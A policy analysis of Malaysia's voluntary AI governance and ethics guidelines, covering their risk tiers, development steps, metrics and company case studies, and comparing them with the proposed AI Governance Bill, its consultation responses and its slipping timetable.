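Some of the real laws also fit poorly. For accountability, MOSTI lists the Act that set up Malaysia's intellectual property office and an Act on telemedicine, neither of which is a general law on who is responsible for harm caused by AI. The privacy and security row is much better, listing the PDPA, the Computer Crimes Act 1997 and the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. MOSTI cites no sections of any Act and does not explain why it chose each one, so the shopping-centre company would be safer making its own list with a lawyer.

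### The risk tiers and face recognition

Part B suggests grouping AI systems by the harm they could do. MOSTI takes its tiers from a European Parliament web page of 2023 about the EU's AI Act, which was not yet final at the time. The text names four tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), but the table combines the last two:

| Tier | Examples | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Manipulating vulnerable people; social scoring; real-time and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition | Prohibit |
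| High | AI in products; biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control | Regulate heavily |
| Minimal and low | Deepfakes and other generated media; games and spam filters; AI that can talk to people, understand emotions or recognise faces | Partly regulate or leave unregulated |

Face recognition could therefore belong to any of the three tiers. The shopping centres might use it in several ways:

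- Security cameras compare every passing shopper with photos of suspected shoplifters. This is real-time, remote identification, so it is in the unacceptable tier.
- A staff entrance compares an employee's face with the photo on file. This is a use of biometrics, so it is probably high risk.
- A photo booth detects where a face is so that it can focus. It does not identify anyone, and low risk seems right.

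These uses differ in whether the system identifies people, and whether those people know about it and have agreed to take part. The low-risk description makes none of these distinctions and refers only to AI that can "recognize faces", so a supplier could cite it to defend the shoplifter cameras. Combining two tiers causes another problem, because the same column says users must know when they are dealing with AI but also describes AI that interacts with people as unregulated.

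The AIGE guidelines cannot ban anything, whatever its tier. The Commissioner's 2026 guidelines treat commercial face recognition as permissible with safeguards. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) gives facial recognition for personalised discounts as an example of systematic monitoring, one of the factors that can make an impact assessment necessary. Companies should also obtain explicit consent if they use biometric data for automated decisions. Shopping centres would find it hard to get this consent from everyone who walks past a camera.

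### Part C: the development process

Part C sets out a process for building AI. Suppose a contractor is building a system for a hospital that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Data governance: the contractor collects X-rays that represent the hospital's patients, labels them accurately and protects the patients' privacy.
2. Training and validation: it chooses a model, trains it and tests it on X-rays that the model has not seen. If the model is right on 98% of the training images but only 80% of the new ones, it has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned details that do not apply to other patients.
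3. Deployment: the hospital starts to use the model. Doctors learn what it can and cannot do, and how to report problems.
4. Monitoring: staff watch for bias and for data drift, which is a change in the data the system receives. A new X-ray machine could cause drift. The contractor tests any update before releasing it.
5. Emergency shut-off: somebody can disable the system if it behaves unexpectedly.
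6. Performance index: the contractor measures fairness, bias, explainability and accountability over time.
7. Risk analysis: it identifies what could go wrong and reduces those risks.
8. Feedback: it uses complaints and monitoring results to improve the system.
9. Documentation and reporting: it records the data sources, the model's design and the actions taken, and reports to users, regulators and the public.

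Risk analysis comes after deployment, which is a weakness because the hospital should know the main risks before the first patient has an X-ray. Part B's advice to manage risk at every stage is better. The shut-off step also doesn't specify who may use the switch or when. Turning off the system is safe only if the hospital has enough doctors to read the X-rays without it.

Part C includes a separate six-step method for assessing risk, which MOSTI credits to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It begins with the system's effect on national or homeland security, and several of its questions are about how an adversary could exploit the system. This might help protect a hospital from hackers, but it would be a poor way to find out that its diagnostic model misses pneumonia in older patients.

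### Life-cycle stages, tools and metrics

Part C also divides an AI system's life into four stages, with suggested tools and metrics for each:

| Stage | Examples of tools | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data collection and algorithm development | Scrapy, Scikit-learn, PyTorch | Data completeness, accuracy, precision |
| Testing and validation | PyTest, LIME | Precision, recall, F1 score |
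| Deployment and use | TorchServe, Kubeflow | Processing speed, uptime, response time |
| Operation and monitoring | MLflow, Prometheus | Accuracy, efficiency, robustness, fairness |

The choice of metric can change the assessment of a system. Suppose the contractor tests its model on 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show pneumonia. The model flags 80 X-rays, and 40 of those show pneumonia.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The model correctly flags 40 X-rays and correctly clears 910, so its accuracy is 95%.
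- Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia: 40 out of 80, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the model finds: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is about 0.62.

A model that never flagged anyone would also have an accuracy of 95%, because 950 of the X-rays are clear, but its recall would be zero. Part C defines most of these metrics correctly but does not warn developers that a model can have high accuracy and still miss every case, or suggest a minimum score. For pneumonia, the hospital would probably care most about recall, since a missed case can be more dangerous than a false alarm.

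Fairness is listed as a metric only in the last stage, when the system is already in use. The testing instructions include checking for bias, so developers should measure fairness then too. All the suggested data collection tools are for web scraping, the automatic copying of information from websites. Part B mentions web scraping as an opaque practice that can create legal liability, but Part C gives no advice on avoiding this.

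The suggested performance indexes are further from what a developer needs. Appendix 7 suggests measuring safety with an index of air and water quality, and happiness with the Happy City Index, which covers things like transport and housing. Part C suggests crime rates and Gross National Happiness. These measures describe a place or a country, so the hospital would learn almost nothing from them about its X-ray system.

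Some of the toolkits would be more useful, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which can measure bias, and Captum, which helps to explain a model's decisions. MOSTI also mentions AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, and says that the toolkits it lists are examples, not endorsements.

### Advice for contractors

Part C includes advice for contractors, who may have little say over a project. It answers a hypothetical contractor's question about how to adopt responsible AI when the contract does not require it. The ministry admits that this is difficult and suggests explaining the risks to the client, negotiating contract terms on ethics and transparency, and following the principles internally to show that they work.

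The third is the most practical, because it may not need the client's permission. The X-ray contractor could compare the model's recall for men and women and document the results even if the hospital had not asked. The other two depend on the client being willing to listen and perhaps pay more. A small contractor that insists on extra terms could lose the work to a competitor that does not. Part C does not cover who should pay for the additional testing, or when a contractor should refuse a job. Buyers have more power, since they can make responsible AI a condition of the contract.

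### WISE AI and the other company cases

Part C ends its practical advice with four company cases. WISE AI, a Malaysian company, sells a system that lets businesses check a new customer's identity online. The system looks for signs of identity fraud, reads the text on the identity card, checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and compares faces. WISE AI says it owns the technology for all four tasks, stores the data locally and does not share the processing with other companies.

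The case has an entry for each of the seven principles and includes two figures. The first is 99.5% uptime, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year. The second is a false acceptance rate below 5%. This rate normally means the share of impostors that a system wrongly accepts, so nearly 50 out of 1,000 could pass. That would be a loose limit for a bank, although the system's other checks might catch some of these impostors. The figure appears as an example of best practice, so it may be a target rather than a measured result. The entry does not identify the component it applies to.

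The case gives no false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine customers the system turns away. Readers need both rates because a stricter system usually stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. WISE AI also says that its data collection and models have "no bias" and that it designed its face recognition for a wide variety of Southeast Asian faces. The case does not include error rates for different ethnic groups, which would help to test these claims.

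The certifications are somewhat better evidence. WISE AI lists an international standard for its liveness check (ISO 30107) and a NIST evaluation for its face recognition. It also cites a testing programme it completed under MOSTI, the ministry that published the case, though validation of its fraud detection was still pending.

For transparency, WISE AI discloses who owns the technology. If the system rejects a customer's face, she can find out from this whom to blame, but not why it rejected her or how to challenge the result.

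The other cases have similar limits. TIME dotCom, a telecoms company, presents free data transfer as fairness. PETRONAS describes checks on data quality but gives no results. Anhsin Technology, which makes a chatbot for schools, says that only its own system processes personal data and that it stores the data locally. But it also lists a connection to OpenAI among its technologies. If the chatbot sends parents' or children's messages through that connection, OpenAI would receive them.

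All four companies contributed to the guidelines, and their case studies read like sales material. They are reasonable evidence of how Malaysian companies interpret the seven principles, but not of how well the companies' systems work. None describes a failure or a change a company made because of the principles.

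## How the guidelines were received, and the proposed AI law

### First reactions

Ministers presented the guidelines as a first step. The Star reported that at the launch, Chang Lih Kang, the science minister, hoped parts of them would eventually become law, but also said existing laws were adequate. He may have meant adequate for now, since he then mentioned how fast AI was advancing. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, said the guidelines could strengthen existing laws such as the Cyber Security Act 2024. Voluntary guidelines cannot change an Act, but a regulator could treat them as a description of good practice.

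Azree Nazri, a researcher at Universiti Putra Malaysia, reacted the next day in The Star's *Expert* (2024). He called the guidelines pivotal for the country's AI industry but wanted a code of ethics to cover private companies as well as government bodies. MOSTI had already written Part C of the guidelines for private companies, so either he wanted something firmer or the launch had left their scope unclear.

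Law firms mostly explained the guidelines to their clients. LHAG's *TECH Alert* (2024) pointed out that many people may not realise they are using AI, and said the guidelines inform end users of "their rights and responsibilities". This description was too favourable, because several of the consumer rights in Part A had no basis in Malaysian law.

### Evidence of use

There seems to be no published survey of how many organisations know about the guidelines or follow them. MOSTI set up no register or reporting system that could show this, so the level of compliance is unknown.

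The best available evidence of the guidelines' influence is that the National AI Office built on them in its practical guide and PIKOM wrote its own version of the principles. The practical guide also adds advice, such as a warning that organisations often overlook testing a model before deployment. But neither document shows that a bank or hospital has changed an AI system because of the guidelines.

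The Ministry of Digital (2025) launched separate guidelines for the public sector on 27 February 2025. About three weeks earlier, the government had announced that 445,000 public officers would get generative AI tools from Google. Naidu and kristin criticise the public-sector guidelines and related data policies for treating data management as a way to improve efficiency rather than protect privacy.

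Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, took comments on a discussion paper about AI until 17 October 2025, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. This work could eventually matter more to banks than the guidelines do, because the central bank can make rules they must follow.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance value its flexibility. Deloitte's *AI Governance in Action* presents the guidelines as something companies can adapt to their own sector while they prepare for later regulation. MOSTI similarly says in Part B that ethical frameworks can come "in place of or before legal regulation".

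A law could also cost small companies more than the guidelines do. A company with four employees and a booking chatbot could work through MOSTI's checklist in an afternoon, but a legal duty might require it to carry out risk assessments, keep records and hire a lawyer. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that small and medium-sized companies may "lack the resources to navigate complex regulatory requirements".

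Strict rules could also discourage useful AI. NUS's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026), a summary of a roundtable with the Ministry of Digital, describes the aim as "addressing misuse while avoiding missed use". An example of missed use would be a rural clinic giving up an accurate screening tool because it feared the paperwork.

Chang wanted to give companies a reference "before introducing new laws", which would give the government time to learn what works. This is a good reason to start with guidance, but the government can learn only if somebody collects the results, and MOSTI made no arrangements to do so.

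Some calls for flexibility are compatible with a binding law. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, told Bank Negara that regulation of AI in finance should remain "flexible and principles-based", and a binding law could be written that way.

### The case for binding rules

Khazanah Research Institute, which contributed to the guidelines, called for stronger institutions even before the launch. On 2 September 2024 it proposed a central national agency to coordinate AI adoption and governance, according to Bernama's *KRI Suggests Govt Establish Central National AI Agency* (2024). Its later report, based on interviews and a roundtable, identified three risks: falling behind in adopting AI, unsafe systems with unintended consequences, and malicious use. The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) said these findings showed an "urgent need for regulatory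 action".

Naidu and kristin go further, arguing that relying on voluntary ethics "risks creating an accountability vacuum", in which the government states broad principles but nobody audits systems or protects people's rights. One of their examples is the Ministry of Home Affairs, which has used AI to analyse 1.2 million criminal records to try to predict crime. The guidelines do not oblige the ministry to test that system for bias, publish the results or hear complaints. Naidu and kristin want an independent body with the power to restrict or ban high-risk systems, a public register of the government's high-risk AI, and a way for people to get redress.

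They argue more from missing duties than from documented failures in Malaysia. This weakens their case a little, but without a duty to report problems, many failures would never become public.

The two sides partly agree. Naidu and kristin also want rules for individual sectors, on top of a common minimum, and few supporters of flexibility object to stricter rules for dangerous uses. Voluntary guidance is reasonable for the booking chatbot but not for predictive policing, where the people at risk cannot choose another supplier and the agency has little to lose by ignoring the advice.

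### What MOSTI wanted from a future law

MOSTI expected legislation. In Part B it says that current laws apply "while waiting for the Federal Government to develop a specific AI law", and Part A contains proposals for changing the law on generative AI. They include:

- requiring companies to disclose immediately when they use AI to generate content or recommendations;
- setting standards for the quality and accuracy of generated content;
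- making companies liable for harmful or misleading content, such as defamation;
- requiring explicit consent before companies train models on users' data; and
- creating specialist units in regulators, with regular audits of companies' AI systems.

MOSTI introduces these only as suggestions the government could consider. They also leave out some difficult details. For example, the proposal on liability does not settle whether a chatbot's maker, its user or both should pay if the user writes a defamatory post with it.

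Part B also calls an independent advisory agency "essential" and recommends a feasibility study to work out what it would require. No such study appears to have been published. The agency would advise the government free from commercial or political interests and also promote Malaysia's competitiveness in AI. These roles could conflict if, for instance, a profitable product turned out to be unsafe.

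### Who and what the Bill would cover

On 10 July 2026, NAIO published its consultation paper on the AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond. The paper contains proposals, not draft clauses. According to CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*, NAIO is worried about "differing standards and approaches" across sectors and existing tools that work only after something has gone wrong.

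According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the Bill would cover AI systems designed, developed, sold or used in Malaysia, and any system used by a deployer established there, even if the servers are abroad. Its two exemptions would be for personal or household use and for systems used solely for national defence or security. Neither law firm mentions a general exemption for government agencies in its summary, so the Bill might apply to agencies that the PDPA does not cover.

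The duties would fall on developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that adapts or integrates someone else's model. A deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system. One organisation can be both, and its responsibility would depend on how much control it has. The reviewers proposed a similar division of responsibility for the guidelines in their comment about Salesforce.

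### Duties and risk tiers

Developers and deployers would need to have "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. Due regard means actively applying the principles in proportion to the system's context and possible impact.

The deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, used a stronger term when he told Parliament that the Bill would create a statutory duty of care for those who develop and implement AI, as reported in The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia's AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). The difference could matter a great deal because people harmed by a breach of a duty of care can often claim compensation, whereas a duty to have due regard usually concerns how an organisation makes its decisions. Neither law firm's summary uses the phrase "duty of care", so the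 draft text will have to show which duty the Bill would impose.

NAIO starts its risk framework with four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Constitution, and contravention of any written law. The list is not exhaustive. Assessors would consider how likely the harm is, how severe and widespread it would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Baker McKenzie describe what follows for each tier:

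| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Prohibition |
| 2. High | Nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3. Low | The system presents no foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles, good practice and lighter compliance |

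The intent test is a major change from the guidelines, in which MOSTI suggested prohibiting particular uses, such as social scoring. Under NAIO's test, an agency that scored citizens' behaviour because it sincerely wanted to improve society would not be in Tier 1. The same software could also move between tiers, since a voice-cloning tool might be low risk when an audiobook publisher uses it but unacceptable when a fraudster does.

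### Incidents, sandboxes and enforcement

Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses. A hospital that noticed its X-ray model had started to miss pneumonia would have to report this even if doctors had caught every error in time. The public could complain through a separate channel. NAIO hopes to collect enough reports to spot weaknesses that affect several organisations, which the voluntary guidelines provide no way to do.

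A new Central AI Authority would investigate incidents and could issue directions to reduce risk. It could also delegate powers to existing regulators. The Authority or these regulators would run sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test a system before all the rules apply.

Penalties are the largest gap, since neither law firm's summary mentions any. In *From capacity to capability* (2026), KPMG had expected enforcement provisions for negligence and harm. Without penalties, the Authority's directions might have little more effect than the guidelines.

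### The guidelines and the Bill compared

| Point | Guidelines | Proposed Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Audience | End users; policymakers; developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers | Developers and deployers |
| Principles | Seven | Five |
| Highest risk tier | Particular uses, such as social scoring | Any system intended to cause harm |
| Disclosure of AI use | Proposed as a legal duty for generative AI | Transparency in proportion to risk |
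| Liability | Proposed for harmful generated content | Traceable responsibility, with no published rule on compensation |
| Audits | Recommended | Promised by a minister, but absent from the two summaries |
| Incidents | Feedback and voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting, including near misses |
| Oversight | Feasibility study on an advisory agency | Central AI Authority with powers to investigate |

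The Bill would be stronger than the guidelines on nearly every point of enforcement, but fairness, inclusiveness, and human benefit and happiness are no longer separate principles. NAIO mentions fairness as one result of good data governance, but a bank with accurate data could still turn away the Kedah rice farmers.

The bank that refused Aisyah's loan would be legally required to consider human review and explainability, and she could complain to the Authority. But a refused loan counts as one of the four harms only if it breaks a law, so the bank might be able to treat its scoring system as low risk. The published proposals also do not clearly entitle her to the reason she was refused, a new decision or compensation.

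### Responses to the consultation

One detailed submission came from BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce. Microsoft and Salesforce both contributed to the guidelines.

BSA's best argument is that, under the phrase "contravention of any written law", a breach of the rules on buying office supplies could count the same as a breach of a law that prevents injury. BSA would instead define high-risk systems by their use, with a closed list of decisions about employment, credit, housing, education, healthcare and insurance. On this point, the industry's proposal would protect Aisyah better than NAIO's, because it would make credit scoring high risk. With a closed list, however, the stricter duties would not apply to a harmful new use until somebody updated the list.

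BSA also wants NAIO to delete the unacceptable tier, arguing that the Penal Code already covers people who intend harm. If the tier stays, it should list specific practices, and a developer should not face sanctions because a customer misused a general-purpose system. A list of practices would be clearer than a test of intent and would bring the Bill closer to the guidelines. Deleting the tier would go too far, since some practices can be unacceptable even when nobody intends harm.

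BSA would limit mandatory incident reports to high-risk uses and normally make the deployer responsible for them. It notes that the paper sets no thresholds or deadlines, and that companies already report data breaches and cyber incidents to other authorities. A single report for overlapping duties would be sensible, but excusing developers is harder to justify. If a vendor sold the same faulty model to ten hospitals, each hospital might see one odd result, and only the vendor could see the pattern.

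BSA asks for another consultation on the draft text and for 12 to 18 months to comply after the detailed rules appear. The request for consultation is particularly reasonable because NAIO plans to leave many practical requirements to later regulations, codes and standards.

### Copyright, deepfakes and children

MOSTI had postponed generative AI and intellectual property to the next version of the guidelines. The government now says that copyright enforcement will stay under existing law, mainly the Copyright Act 1987. Wilson said in Media Selangor's *AI Governance Bill mandates risk management, accountability* (2026) that the Bill would add risk assessments, transparency requirements and audits to help authorities find AI systems that may infringe copyright. A novelist whose books a company had copied to train a model would still rely on the Copyright Act, but records from these measures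 might help her prove the copying.

Gobind has described the Bill's role in curbing deepfakes in similar terms, as a "preventive layer on top of existing laws", according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). In October 2026 his ministry added that developers of children's chatbots would have to regularly assess risks and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). These promises are more specific than the principles in the July paper.

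### A slipping timetable

The government has postponed the Bill several times:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gobind says drafting is in its final phase; the government plans to take the legal framework to Cabinet in June 2026 |
| March and April 2026 | MyDIGITAL, the corporation hosting NAIO, invites bids from consultants to help develop and draft the Bill |
| July 2026 | NAIO opens the consultation; advisers still expect the Bill to reach Parliament in 2026 |
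| September 2026 | Gobind expects to table it that quarter, or in the first quarter of 2027 at the latest |
| October 2026 | Gobind expects to table it early in 2027 |

The November claim that the Bill was nearly finished, reported in The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025), is hard to reconcile with what followed. MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* asked for help with basic tasks such as finding gaps in existing laws, and BSA said the July consultation took place "at the pre-drafting stage". The government had probably either set aside an earlier draft or called the Bill nearly finished when it had settled little more than the policy.

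The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026) gives the current deadline. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported that the ministry was still drafting the Bill on 28 October 2026. By early December, there was no sign that it had reached Parliament. Even if the government meets the deadline, Parliament must still pass the Bill, and companies will probably get time to prepare.

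### The AI Safety Institute and the future of the guidelines

The government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November 2026 that the institute would research, test and assess AI risks and develop safety standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). It would be part of AI Malaysia, a new government body for AI expertise.

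The institute would provide some of the expert advice MOSTI wanted from an independent agency, but being inside a government body might make it less independent. Its work would also overlap with the Central AI Authority's safety function, and ministers have not yet explained how the two would divide that work.

They also have not explained what would happen to the guidelines once the Bill became law. The Bill could leave them in place, and MOSTI's advice could still help with low-risk systems, for which NAIO wants lighter compliance. But companies would then have seven voluntary principles and five binding ones, as well as the AI Code of Ethics that the government is preparing. If MOSTI keeps the guidelines, it will need to revise them to explain how the two sets of principles relate.
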